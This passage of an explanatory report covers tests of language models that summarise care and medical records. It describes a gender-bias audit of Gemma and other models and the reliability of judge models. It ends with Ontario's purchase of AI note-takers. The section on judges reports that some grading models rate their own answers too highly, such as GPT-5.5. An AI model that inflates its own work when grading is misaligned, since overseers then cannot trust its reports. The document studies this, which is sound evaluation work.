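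The table also shows that Gemma used more physical-health terms for women than Llama 3 did for either sex. A council that chose Llama 3 because it treats men and women alike might therefore get less health detail about everybody. Counting terms is a crude measure of completeness, though, since Gemma may just have written more.

Rickman used a chi-squared test to check whether each gap could be due to chance. If gender made no difference, Gemma's 29,456 physical-health terms should split about evenly, with 14,728 for each sex. The test squares each count's distance from the expected number, divides by the expected number, and adds the results:

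(14,391 − 14,728)² / 14,728 + (15,065 − 14,728)² / 14,728 = 7.71 + 7.71 = 15.42

For two counts, chance alone produces a value above 3.84 5% of the time and a value above 15.42 less than once in 10,000 times (a p-value of about 0.00009).

Even if a model were perfectly fair, 1,000 tests at the 5% level would produce about 50 false alarms, meaning differences that arise by chance. Rickman ran 16 tests on themes and thousands on single words, so he adjusted the p-values with the Benjamini–Hochberg method. This method ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and multiplies each by the number of tests divided by its rank. The physical-health result ranks first of 16, so its p-value becomes 0.00009 × 16/1, or about 0.001. The result for appearance ranks fourth, and its p-value rises from 0.003 to 0.013. T5's heavier use of subjective language about men ranks fifth, and its p-value rises from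 0.035 to 0.111, so it is no longer significant. Accepting only adjusted values below 0.05 keeps the expected share of false alarms among the accepted results to about 5%.

The chi-squared test also assumes that the 29,456 terms are independent, but they aren't. Gemma summarised each version of a record six times, and those six summaries will tend to repeat the same diagnoses. This makes large gaps between the men's and women's counts more likely to arise by chance than the test assumes. But both versions of a record contain the same illnesses, so the two counts tend to rise and fall together, which makes chance gaps smaller.

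You can't tell from the totals alone which effect is larger. The unadjusted result would stay significant unless the true variance were about four times the assumed variance (15.42 / 3.84). A better test would calculate one difference for each of the 617 people and check whether the average differs from zero. That average is about 1.1 extra physical-health terms for the male version across six summaries, or one extra term in every five or six summaries.

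### Counting words

For single words, Rickman did compare men and women within the same record and at the same length limit. He used a Poisson regression, a standard method for counts, and accepted a difference in a word's frequency only if it was significant both in this regression and in the adjusted chi-squared test (or an equivalent test for rare words). By this standard, 34 words differed in Gemma's summaries, 21 in BART's, two in T5's and none in Llama 3's.

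| Word in Gemma's summaries | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| text | 5,042 | 2,726 |
| describe | 3,295 | 1,764 |
| despite | 753 | 478 |
| require | 1,498 | 1,845 |
| unable | 276 | 373 |
| complex | 105 | 167 |
| disabled | 1 | 18 |

Most of these differences fit Rickman's conclusion that Gemma was more direct about men's needs. Gemma called men "disabled" and "unable" to do things, and tended to describe women as managing "despite" their problems. But "able", "happy" and "Saturday" were also significantly more common for men, and these words fit the conclusion less well.

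The largest gap was in the word "text", because Gemma often opened a woman's summary by describing the document ("The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs") and a man's by describing the man ("Mr Smith has care needs"). This pattern may also account for some of the missing health terms, because a summary that begins by describing the document easily turns into a list of topics. One woman's summary lists her medical history, mobility, toileting and personal care as topics the text covers, without describing what is wrong with any of them. If this is the main cause, a prompt that forbids such openings might remove much of the bias. Rickman didn't test one, and it remains unclear why Gemma used these openings more often for women.

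### Two pairs of summaries, and what went missing

In one pair, the person is 84 and lives alone. Gemma's summary of the man's version mentions "a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility". Its summary of the same record about a woman includes her age and the fact that she lives alone, then continues: "Despite her limitations, she is independent and able to maintain her personal care." A manager with time to visit only one person would probably choose the man.

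The other pair of summaries describes a person who went into hospital after a fall. The man's summary lists "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the woman's refers to her "healthcare journey" and "subsequent health complications". Nothing in the woman's summary is false, so a reviewer looking for hallucinations would pass it.

Rickman picked these examples to illustrate the pattern, and he doesn't count how many pairs differ this much. Any one pair might also differ by chance. The older models produced some equally striking pairs. BART's summary for one woman said that she "continues to make unwise decisions about her care needs", but its summary for the man left this out. BART used "unwise" 12 times for women and five times for men, which is too few to be statistically significant. Rickman notes that even one such sentence could affect how a care worker treats the person.

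When a diagnosis appears only in the man's summary, either the model left it out of the woman's or it invented it for the man. To find out which, Rickman searched every summary for 54 medical terms and checked whether any that appeared were also in the source. That came to about 1.6 million checks (29,616 × 54). He found 18 invented terms, 11 in women's summaries and seven in men's. Gemma's gap in physical-health terms alone was 674, too large for invention to explain, so Rickman concludes that the model was omitting women's health problems.

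The 18 cases amount to about one per 1,650 summaries. Dividing them by the 1.6 million checks gives a much lower rate, about 0.001%, but most of those checks were for illnesses that had nothing to do with the person. Neither figure is a general hallucination rate, because the checks covered only the 54 terms on the list and would have missed an invented fall or an invented daughter.

### How far the findings reach

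The study shows fairly convincingly that this version of Gemma, used in this way, summarised men and women differently. The differences appeared in tone, topics and words, and Rickman found a similar pattern when he repeated the analysis on about 400 synthetic care notes. The same procedure produced no differences with Llama 3, so it doesn't seem to create them by itself.

One weakness is that Llama 3 wrote the test texts, which may have made them easier for it to summarise evenly than for Gemma. Llama 3 also helped to compile the lists of terms. The check on the pairs would miss some changes, such as one word replaced by another, although Rickman reports that the theme terms matched. Repeating the swap with a different model would show whether using Llama 3 to write the texts affected the results.

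The records were also short, with at most 500 words, while real care files can span decades. Rickman sees no compelling reason to expect gendered language to differ with longer texts. That seems reasonable for wording, but less so for omissions. A model that has to reduce 100 pages to one must leave out nearly everything, which creates more opportunities for inclusion bias.

Both 2024 models were small. Gemma had 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and Llama 3 had 8 billion. Tools in use today may run on much larger and newer models. The test also covered only gender, in one council, where 69% of the people were recorded as white British. Rickman recommends similar tests for ethnicity and other protected characteristics.

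The biggest gap in the evidence is whether differences between the summaries change the care people receive. Rickman didn't show the summaries to social workers or measure any decision. In the working paper that preceded the article, Rickman (2025) expects summaries to matter most when the reader doesn't know the case, for example when a manager decides which cases to allocate first. He thinks an in-person assessment would correct some of the false impression, but probably not all of it. This is plausible but untested. Researchers could test it by giving social workers a randomly chosen summary from each pair and asking how urgent the case is and how many hours of care the person needs.

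The Guardian's headline, *AI tools used by English councils downplay women’s health issues, study finds* (2025), overstated the evidence. Rickman had tested open models, and he told the newspaper that nobody knew which models councils were using. Google said its teams would examine the findings. It added that the study had used the first generation of Gemma, that the model, now in its third generation, should perform better, and that Google had never said Gemma should be used for medical purposes.

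Google's point about the model's age is fair, since a result for one version doesn't automatically apply to the next. But a new version could also be worse, so the expectation of better performance needs testing. Rickman's code and synthetic notes are public, so Google or anyone else could repeat the test on a newer Gemma. The point about medical use would be stronger if developers of open models could control what others build with them.

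### Larger audits and what they measure

Audits can be far bigger when the model's output is a label instead of a text. Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, describe one with 1.9 billion data points. For each of 12 tasks, they generated about 1,000 sentences with a blank for a name, then had 16 open models classify each sentence with different names filled in. For example, one sentence describes funding claims that collapsed when partners asked for verification, and the right label is "not credible" whether the name is Sweden or Algeria.

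To score a name in a sentence, Elbouanani and colleagues weight the probability that the model gives each label by how favourable the label is. They then subtract the average score for all names in that sentence, divide by the standard deviation, and average over the sentences. A positive result means that the model treats the name more favourably than others on the same evidence. The total is huge because the counts multiply. For companies alone, 1,200 names × 1,000 sentences × 4 tasks × 3 languages × 16 models × 4 prompts makes about 920 million.

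On average, the models favoured left-wing and centrist politicians (+0.040) over right-wing ones (−0.052), and Western countries (+0.277) over those of the Global South (−0.053). Larger models were more biased than smaller ones, so a council can't assume that a model bigger than Rickman's would be fairer. Models fine-tuned to follow instructions were less biased than the versions without that training, but in the same directions.

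Elbouanani and colleagues caution against applying their results to generated text, and their large audit used single sentences, so it is weaker evidence about care summaries than Rickman's 29,616 outputs. However, bias scores from synthetic sentences correlated strongly with scores from real text (0.74 to 0.98 for the two versions of Llama 3 reported in most detail). This is encouraging for testers who can't share confidential records and could use synthetic text instead.

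Huijzer and Chen (2025), in *Discrimination by LLMs*, came closer to testing whether biased summaries affect decisions. They worked with UWV, the Dutch agency for employment and social security, and used 70 short requests for things such as a loan, a visa or welfare, each with arguments on both sides. They varied the applicant's age, gender and background, either stating gender and background outright or implying them through a name. They then had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o either decide the request or summarise it.

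The decisions were clearly biased, generally in favour of women, younger people and African Americans. To test the summaries, Huijzer and Chen removed any words that revealed the applicant's group, then had a model decide each request from the remaining text. If a summary had left out some groups' best arguments, those groups should have received fewer approvals. Across 176,400 summarisation prompts, they found almost no such effect. The only significant difference was by age, in GPT-3.5's English summaries, and they suspect it was a false positive.

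This result is reassuring about two widely used models, but it doesn't contradict Rickman's. The requests averaged only 120 words, so there was little to leave out. They were also fictional and covered people of working age. The second step measured a model's decision, but a caseworker might respond to tone in ways that a model doesn't. Measuring decisions is still a better guide to consequences than counting words, and future tests of care summaries could adopt it.

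In the Dutch study, the same models made biased decisions but wrote nearly unbiased summaries, which matches a wider pattern. *Bias in Language Models* (2024) reports that bias results from one realistic use are largely uncorrelated with results from another. *HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues, 2025) compared eight models on 12 datasets and found similar inconsistency. On its scale from 0 to 1, where higher is fairer, Claude 4 scored 0.81 on medical questions and 0.43 on news summaries, while a small Llama model scored 0.18 and 0.75. The paper also classes news summarisation as a use where bias does only mild harm. That label wouldn't suit a summary that helps to decide someone's care, so an overall fairness score could mislead a council badly.

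### Separating bias from random variation

In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) argue that an audit must first measure how often a model's answer changes when the same prompt is repeated. They cite an audit of emergency triage in which swapping the patient's gender changed between 9.9% and 43.8% of answers, depending on the model. They also cite a study of clinical AI agents in which repeating the prompt changed between 2.5% and 23.7% of actions. If a gender swap and a plain repeat each change 10% of a model's answers, that rate is not evidence that gender affected the answers.

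Their own audit gave 17 models descriptions of patients in pain, varying the patients' race and sex. In the larger of its two parts, none of 1,386 comparisons with a white male patient remained significant after correction for multiple testing. The choice of model and settings mattered far more. Depending on that choice, the same white male patient received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses. The result is strong for pain scores, where the audit could rule out differences of more than one point on a ten-point scale, but weaker for opioid decisions, where the smaller part couldn't rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points.

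Rickman didn't include this kind of baseline. He ran each model once per version at each length limit, and relied on the statistical tests to allow for random variation. A simple improvement would be to summarise the woman's version twice and the man's version once. The difference between the two summaries of the woman's version would show how much variation to expect without changing the gender.

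Null results like Young and Matthews's also help to correct a skewed literature. In *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) reviewed 24 studies and found that 22 reported bias, but they warn that journals publish fewer studies that find none. The conclusion that LLMs are biased is therefore too broad to guide a purchase. Rickman's comparison is more useful because it found clear differences with one 2024 model and none with another, which gives a buyer a reason to test the particular model on offer.

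### No published tests of the tools councils use

More than half of England's councils use LLMs to support social workers, according to LSE, but as of December 2026 no vendor or council appears to have published a counterfactual test of a tool used in English social care. Global Government Forum's *Scribe and prejudice?*, about AI transcription in social work, notes that councils have no detailed information on how the tools compare on bias or accuracy. Social Work Today reports that councils judge such tools largely by efficiency, not by outcomes for the people receiving support.

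Community Care's *AI tool improves direct work in adult social care despite accuracy concerns* describes research on Magic Notes, commissioned by the company that makes it. Practitioners reported spending less time on records and doing better direct work, but they also had some concerns about accuracy. Their impressions are useful evidence about workload, but they can't reveal a bias like Gemma's, because a social worker sees only one version of each summary.

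*Emerging AI issues and trends in adult social care* (Lacey, 2026) summarises discussions with suppliers, sector bodies and councils, including a meeting of 54 people in August 2026. Participants wanted more consistent ways to measure accuracy and equity, and said that time savings were much easier to demonstrate than fairness. Evidence on bias is also limited outside social care, for example in Ontario's purchase of AI note-takers and the Home Office's work on asylum interviews.

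A vendor could start with Rickman's code and synthetic notes, which require no access to real records. Tools that work from recordings need a further test, because swapping the gender in a transcript checks only the summarising step. If the speech recognition makes more mistakes with some accents or with slurred speech, both versions of the transcript will contain those errors.

Rickman thinks regulators who want fairness should make bias measurement compulsory for LLMs in long-term care. On 20 November 2026 the British government published its first national guidance on AI across children's and adult social care. The Department of Health and Social Care's announcement, *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026), cites a pilot in Swindon that cut administrative time by 63%. The announcement gives no figures on the tools' accuracy or bias.

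## Using language models to grade summaries: an experiment with 200 news articles

Having doctors compare all 29,616 of Rickman's summaries with their sources would have cost about £296,000 at £10 a note, the rate paid for first-line checks in the Tortus study. Rickman counted words instead, but word counts don't show whether a sentence is accurate or invented. Testers increasingly use a judge model, a language model that grades another model's output. They can have it apply the same written criteria to every summary and rerun it whenever someone changes the prompt.

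*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies that used judge models on medical tasks. Where researchers compared the judges with human experts, agreement was often moderate to strong but varied a lot from task to task. Much of the variation seems to depend on how the tester asks the question.

### Word overlap

Before LLMs, automatic grading mostly meant comparing a summary with a human-written one. ROUGE, a family of scores from 2004, counts the words or short phrases the two share. Suppose the human summary of Mrs Hale's care note includes "She can no longer cook safely". The false sentence "She can cook safely" would score well because all four of its words appear in the human one. The accurate sentence "Preparing meals is now dangerous for her" would score zero because it shares no words with it. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) points out that a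 longer text can also score higher by repeating parts of the human version.

The method also assumes that the human version is right. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) checked 53 doctor-written notes against the consultation transcripts. The notes came from PriMock, the set of acted consultations that the Tortus study used. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and the average was 10.7. Missing facts were the most common kind. Some of those facts may not have belonged in a short note, but a tool that included them would gain nothing under ROUGE and could score lower.

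### Checking a summary claim by claim

A judge model can check a summary directly against its source in three steps. It first splits the summary into separate claims. The opening sentence of Summary A, the flawed summary of Mrs Hale's note, contains five: she is 84, lives alone, walks with a frame, fell twice in February and broke her wrist. The judge then looks for the passage in the source that bears on each claim. Finally, it labels each claim as supported, contradicted or not mentioned. The note doesn't mention a broken wrist, and it contradicts the later claim that her daughter visits daily. A person can check each label quickly because the judge gives the passage it relied on.

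Each step can go wrong. Splitting "she had chest pain in 2019" carelessly could drop the date and leave the claim "she had chest pain", which has a different meaning in a note about today. The search can also miss evidence that is spread over several pages.

*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) compared checking a summary claim by claim with grading it all at once. The measure was balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faithful summaries that a grader passes and the share of unfaithful ones that it flags, so guessing scores 50%. Over four datasets, GPT-4o averaged 73.0% claim by claim and about 77% with the two better whole-summary prompts. Four of seven specialised detectors did better claim by claim. The GPT-4o prompts also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of splitting a summary into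 claims. The main benefit of splitting may be that people can check the result.

People also disagree about single claims. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026), a small OpenAI model and two graduate students each labelled 200 claims as true or false. The model agreed with one student 76.5% of the time and with the other 77.0%, while the students agreed with each other 73.0% of the time. The model was as good as a student by this measure, but 73.0% agreement is a low standard.

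### The Guardian experiment

In pairwise judging, the judge reads the source and two summaries labelled A and B, then picks the better one. This works for choosing between two products or prompts, but it gives no error rate, and the better summary may still be unacceptable.

*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tests how stable these verdicts are. Zarei and colleagues collected 200 science articles the Guardian published between July and October 2025, recent enough that the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. Four open models, from OpenAI, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba, summarised each article, giving six pairs of summaries per article. Four judges (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini, GPT-OSS-120b and DeepSeek-V3.1) compared every pair in both orders, so each judge gave 2,400 verdicts. The researchers also varied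 whether the article came before or after the summaries in the prompt.

In the first drafts, the longer summary won 74% of the pairs in which the judge picked a winner, even though winners were only 13 or 14 words longer on average. Zarei and colleagues then set a target word count of a tenth of the article's length. Depending on the model, only 7% to 60% of first drafts came within 10% of the target, so a program counted the words, told the model how far off it was and asked again, up to 100 times. All but four of the 800 summaries eventually met the limits. The average gap between winner and loser shrank to about one word, and the longer summary won 57% of the time.

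Zarei and colleagues call this a bias towards length, but some of the preference may have been justified, because a longer summary can hold more facts. Without human ratings, nobody can say how much. A buyer comparing two tools should control length in any case, or the wordier tool will have an advantage.

The order of the summaries had a large effect even when their lengths matched. Swapping the two summaries can't change which is better, so a judge that picks the same position both times must be wrong at least once. When the judges had to choose a winner, they picked the same position both times in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the layout, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

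The judges tended to pick whichever summary was next to the article. When the article came first and each pair was shown in both orders, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose whichever summary came first for 52% of pairs and whichever came second for 1%. With the article last, those figures were 7% and 26%. The summary next to the article had the advantage in seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout. A vendor could therefore improve its results by always putting its own summaries next to the article.

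Zarei and colleagues suggest that the position of the summaries determines the verdict when a judge can't distinguish between them. This is plausible for summaries of equal length by capable models. But the pairs with inconsistent verdicts were barely more alike than the rest (0.876 versus 0.868 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical), so the explanation is still a conjecture.

### Allowing a tie, and asking for reasons first

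Zarei and colleagues tried two remedies. One let the judge answer "Equal". The other, which they call reflection, had the judge write a separate analysis of each summary before comparing them. They tested both with a prompt that asked for separate verdicts on consistency with the article, informativeness, coherence and fluency. They now also counted it as order disagreement when a judge answered "Equal" in one order and named a winner in the other.

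Using both remedies cut order disagreement by 44% to 65% compared with the same four-part prompt without either. The table gives the percentages for each judge.

| Judge | Position of article | Disagreement, one overall choice of A or B | Disagreement, four criteria, no remedy | Disagreement, four criteria, both remedies | Same winner in both orders, both remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | First | 28.0 | 73.8 | 36.0 | 13.4 |
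| GPT-4o-mini | Last | 45.9 | 82.2 | 36.4 | 8.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | First | 27.1 | 40.3 | 18.2 | 14.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | Last | 48.6 | 49.9 | 27.8 | 13.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | First | 25.2 | 32.8 | 11.4 | 25.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | Last | 23.7 | 34.1 | 12.1 | 23.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | First | 53.2 | 40.3 | 18.1 | 23.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Last | 32.7 | 37.5 | 13.0 | 29.2 |

The baseline makes the improvement look somewhat larger, because asking about four criteria had itself made most of the judges less consistent. Compared with a simple choice between A and B, the full procedure still improved consistency in seven of the eight settings, but it made GPT-4o-mini less consistent when the article came first. Adding an "Equal" option to the simple question, with no other change, increased disagreement in six of the eight settings.

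Much of the improvement also came from ties. With both remedies, the judges answered "Equal" in both orders in 51% to 67% of comparisons, and named the same winner twice in only 9% to 29%. Many of those ties may be correct, but a judge that answered "Equal" every time would have no order disagreement. Testers should therefore report both figures.

Even with both remedies, the median disagreement was 43% on informativeness, compared with 15% on consistency with the article and 4% on fluency. Informativeness is about which important facts a summary keeps, and this matters most in a summary of a care record.

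The experiment can't show whether the consistent verdicts were right, because no person graded the summaries. A judge that always preferred the longer summary would give the same answer in either order but still be a bad judge. The four judges also often disagreed with one another, and kappa for each pair of judges was between 0.29 and 0.52. All four date from 2024 or 2025. Stronger models may be more consistent, which a tester can easily check by swapping the order of the summaries.

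### Agreement with experts

Language models used as judges agree with experts best on narrow questions. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025) describes a test in which ten models voted on whether a clinical summary contained particular key facts. Their majority agreed with the majority of seven physicians with a kappa of 0.81. A single physician scored 0.67, although the margins of error overlap. The ten models together also did much better than any one of them.

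Language models grade less reliably when the question is broader. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), specialists and judge models compared AI answers to questions clinicians had asked at work. The judges generally agreed with the specialists about which system was best, but not about the order of the others. On a scale where 1 means the same ranking as the specialists and −1 means the reverse, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.467, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.267 and GPT-5.5 scored −0.200. Combining the judges didn't help (−0.067). These were recent and capable models, so using a stronger judge doesn't automatically fix the problem.

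*AI Consilium* (2026) cites a comparison in which the best of five judges matched clinicians on only some of 11 criteria. The paper recommends validating a judge separately on each criterion, since one that is good at spotting missing facts may be poor at assessing safety.

The choice of expert also matters. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) compared four judges with two clinicians on whether 50 answers expressed appropriate uncertainty. All four judges were more lenient than the stricter clinician. The clinicians agreed only moderately with each other (kappa 0.47), so a vendor could make its judge look better by using the more lenient clinician as the reference.

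### Do judges favour their own outputs?

GPT-5.5 scored low largely because it rated its own answers highly. This self-preference is hard to measure because a model's own answers may really be better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes studies that avoid this problem by using tasks with checkable answers, and notes that judges can also favour other models from their own family.

The size and direction of the effect vary between models. *UDA* (2025) compared how several models rated their own answers with how other judges rated them. On one dataset the difference ranged from −38% to +90%, so some models underrated their own answers. In the Guardian experiment, GPT-OSS-120b was the only model that both wrote and judged summaries. It gave its own summaries a win rate within 1.5 percentage points of what the other judges gave them, while ordinary differences between judges reached about 15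 points. Because only one model could be tested this way, the result is weak evidence about others.

A buyer should at least avoid using a judge model from the developer of the model under test. The FACTS Grounding benchmark, which measures whether answers stick to a supplied document, originally combined judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for this reason. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes the benchmark's second version, which has the same prompts but new judges, chosen after a comparison of several candidates' accuracy.

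### Why judges miss omissions

When a summary omits a fact, it contains nothing about that fact for a judge to look up. Fox and colleagues measured how much this matters by building 500 pairs of consultation notes, each with an intact note and a damaged copy. The copy lacked a fact from the transcript in 298 pairs and had an added or altered fact in the other 202. A good judge should score the damaged copy lower.

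Eight versions of a judge did this correctly for 79% to 94% of the added or altered facts, counting ties as half. For omissions, they scored 50% to 63%, and guessing would give 50%. Real use is harder because the judge has no intact copy for comparison. The version that flagged the most omissions flagged 42% of the notes with a missing fact, but also 32% of the intact ones. Fox and colleagues' own commercial judge scored only 52% on omissions.

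Rewording the prompt and taking several votes didn't solve the problem, but changing the task helped. The judge first listed the facts in the transcript, then checked whether each one appeared in the note. One system built this way caught 24.6% of omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of intact notes. A single long prompt using the same procedure caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%, at lower cost. Both missed most omissions. The original eight judges also ran with reasoning switched off to save time and money, and a judge from Google's Gemini family did somewhat better.

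People miss omissions as well. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught between a quarter and a third of planted errors. They caught omissions about as often as other errors.

These results fit those of the ten-model vote, where the judges had a list of key facts. They are another reason to list in advance what each test summary must contain, rather than rely on asking a judge whether anything is missing.

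Writing such lists takes expert time, so researchers are looking for ways to automate the work. In *OmitEHR*, Lin and Welch (2026) trained a program on summaries that clinicians had written before LLMs came into wide use. It learned which sentences in a record clinicians tend to include, and flags any such sentence that an AI summary leaves out. In a review of 25 hospital admissions, at least one of two clinicians confirmed an average of 5.6 meaningful omissions per summary, compared with 3.3 for a system built on LLM prompts. But the program learns clinicians' habits, so if they used to leave out certain symptoms in women, it may treat those symptoms as unimportant.

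*COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) proposes changing the source instead. In Mrs Hale's note, a tester could replace "warfarin" with another medicine and measure how much less likely a model would be to write the same summary. The probability should fall sharply if the summary mentions warfarin and hardly at all if it doesn't. The tester still has to choose which facts to change.

### Benchmarks for faithfulness

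Public benchmarks measure how reliably automatic graders detect hallucinations. FaithBench has 750 summaries, ten for each of 75 articles, in which people marked the unsupported statements. It is deliberately hard because it uses articles on which existing detectors disagreed. The best unaided judge that Tamber and colleagues tried, OpenAI's o3-mini, reached a balanced accuracy of 68.8%.

They raised this to 84% by showing the judge the other nine summaries of the same article and how humans had marked them. The improved judge caught 322 of 396 clearly unfaithful summaries (81%) and wrongly flagged 27 of 203 faithful ones (13%). But a hospital testing a summariser on new patients won't have nine marked summaries of each record.

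*SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) combines six datasets into a benchmark of 6,461 examples, over half of them summaries. It reports F1, which combines the share of real errors that a grader finds with the share of its flags that are right, and has a maximum of 1. The best scores were 0.52 for marking the exact words at fault and 0.69 for identifying the sentences that contained errors. Specialised detectors did well on text like their training data and worse on other text. One scored 0.84 on summaries from the dataset its training examples came from, but 0.47 on summaries overall. A vendor's accuracy figure from news articles may therefore be a poor guide to accuracy on care records.

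The reference labels have problems too. *Averaging Bias* (2026) explains how one benchmark turned graded human ratings into yes-or-no labels. For some of the benchmark's datasets, a summary counted as faithful only if people had given it five out of five for consistency. A judge that passed a summary rated four would be marked wrong, though many people would agree with the judge.

Other benchmarks rank the models that write summaries. Vectara, a company that sells tools for building AI systems on documents, uses its own detector to grade summaries of more than 7,700 articles. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest hallucination rate, 3.3%, while several models with stronger reasoning, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, exceeded 10%. These models are no longer the newest, and the ranking's accuracy depends on the detector's. Tamber and colleagues, several of whom worked for Vectara, checked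 an earlier version against human markings of ten models' summaries and found that 16 of the 45 pairs of models were in a different order. Their improved judge reduced that number to six.

These rankings also ignore omissions. As Tamber and colleagues point out, a model that copied out the whole article would have no hallucinations.

### From flags to a true error rate

Suppose a tool has written 1,000 sentences, 20 of them unfaithful, and the judge catches 80% of the unfaithful sentences but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It flags 16 unfaithful sentences and 49 faithful ones (5% of 980), and misses four errors. Those 65 flags give an error rate of 6.5%, over three times the true rate of 2%, and only about a quarter of them are correct.

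False alarms also make it harder to compare tools. If a rival tool has a true error rate of 4%, the same judge will flag 8% of its sentences. Its score is then less than a quarter worse, even though it makes twice as many errors.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. It uses the judge's sensitivity (the share of unfaithful sentences that it flags) and specificity (the share of faithful ones that it passes):

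true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this gives (0.065 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.015 / 0.75 = 0.02, which is the true rate.

To estimate the two shares, the tester has experts label a sample of sentences without seeing the judge's verdicts, then compares their labels with the verdicts. This is called calibration. A random sample works badly when errors are rare, because 200 sentences from this tool would contain only about four unfaithful ones, too few to estimate sensitivity. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten faithful and ten unfaithful sentences, then labelling more of whichever kind would reduce the uncertainty most.

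In one of their examples, about 200 labels are enough for a confidence interval 10 percentage points wide. An interval that wide may be fine for a tool that is wrong 30% of the time, but not for one that is wrong 2% of the time. The same 65 flags would imply a true rate of 3.3% if the judge's specificity were 96% instead of 95%, and 0.7% if it were 94%. With 100 faithful and 100 unfaithful sentences for calibration, Lee and colleagues' formula gives an interval from zero to about 7%.

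A judge with this many false alarms is a poor way to measure the rate of rare errors. Experts could estimate that rate more precisely without the judge. If they labelled 200 random sentences and found four errors, the 95% Wilson interval would be 0.8% to 5.0%.

The judge is more useful for deciding which sentences people should read. Experts could check all 65 flagged sentences and confirm the 16 errors, then read a random 200 of the 935 that the judge passed. If they found no errors among those 200, the rule of three would put the number of missed errors at no more than about 14. After reading 265 sentences, the experts could say that between 16 and about 30 of the 1,000 were unfaithful. They would need the random sample to estimate how many errors the judge had missed.

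Calibration done on one tool's output doesn't always hold for another's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measures a judge's quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so a useless judge scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. The judge in the example above scores 0.75. On biology questions, one real judge scored 0.38 when grading answers from one model and only 0.09 when grading those from another. In Fiedler's tests, applying one model's calibration to both could make the worse model look better, with no sign of a problem in the confidence interval. A buyer comparing two tools therefore needs expert labels for output from each.

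The same applies to comparisons between groups of people. If a judge misses more errors in summaries of interviews held through an interpreter, those summaries will look more accurate than they are. Testers would need separate expert labels for each group, including groups with few records.

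## Ontario's purchase of AI note-takers for doctors

The Canadian province of Ontario did a little testing and relied heavily on vendors' statements when it chose AI note-takers for doctors, nurse practitioners and therapists. The Auditor General of Ontario's special report *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (May 2026) lists the points the province awarded for each criterion and the errors the tools made.

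Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, ran the competition. It consulted the Ministry of Health, which partly funded the programme, and two health bodies, Ontario Health and OntarioMD. The competition produced a list of 20 approved vendors from which health-care providers can buy, though they can still buy from others. According to Supply Ontario's *Tender-20123*, the arrangement runs from 27 April 2025 to 27 April 2028.

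The list was a sensible idea, since a small practice can't vet 20 products itself and unvetted tools had caused trouble. In September 2024, a former staff member's unapproved transcription tool recorded an Ontario hospital's meeting about patients and automatically sent the notes to current and former staff.

### Self-attestation, then scoring

Vendors first had to attest that their tools met requirements such as having security controls and producing comprehensive notes. Supply Ontario then scored the vendors that did so against 51 requirements worth 530 points in total. A vendor needed 371 points, or 70%, to get onto the list.

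| Criterion | Maximum points | Average of the 20 approved vendors |
|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 136 |
| Privacy and legal controls | 120 | 83 |
| Security | 93 | 55 |
| Accepting the standard contract | 53 | 47 |
| Clinical format (templates, languages, several speakers) | 47 | 43 |
| Interface, training and pricing | 28 | 23 |
| Accuracy of the notes | 20 | 12 |
| Bias controls | 10 | 6 |
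| Total | 530 | 405 |

Accuracy was worth 20 points, or 4% of the total. A vendor's presence in Ontario was worth 159 points, spread over seven requirements covering things like its headquarters, ownership and local partnerships. These requirements averaged about 23 points each, more than the whole accuracy test.

No criterion had a minimum score at this stage, so a vendor could score zero for accuracy, bias controls and security and still reach 407 of the 530 points, well above the pass mark of 371. (The figure would be 437 if security counted only for the 63 points it has in the audit's main table, without the 30 listed separately for risk assessments and outside audit reports.) A vendor with no presence in Ontario would have lost 159 points and needed full marks on everything else to pass.

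On average, the approved vendors earned about 60% of the points for accuracy, bias controls and security, but 86% for presence in Ontario and 89% for accepting the contract. If Supply Ontario had required 70% on accuracy as well as overall, each vendor would have needed 14 of the 20 accuracy points, but the approved vendors averaged 12.

The security checks also depended on vendors' own statements. Eleven of the 20 vendors supplied no outside audit report or security certificate, and five supplied no assessments of security threats and privacy risks, although all 20 declared that they had the necessary documents. Supply Ontario took the vendors' word that they stored patients' data in Canada.

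### Errors in the test notes

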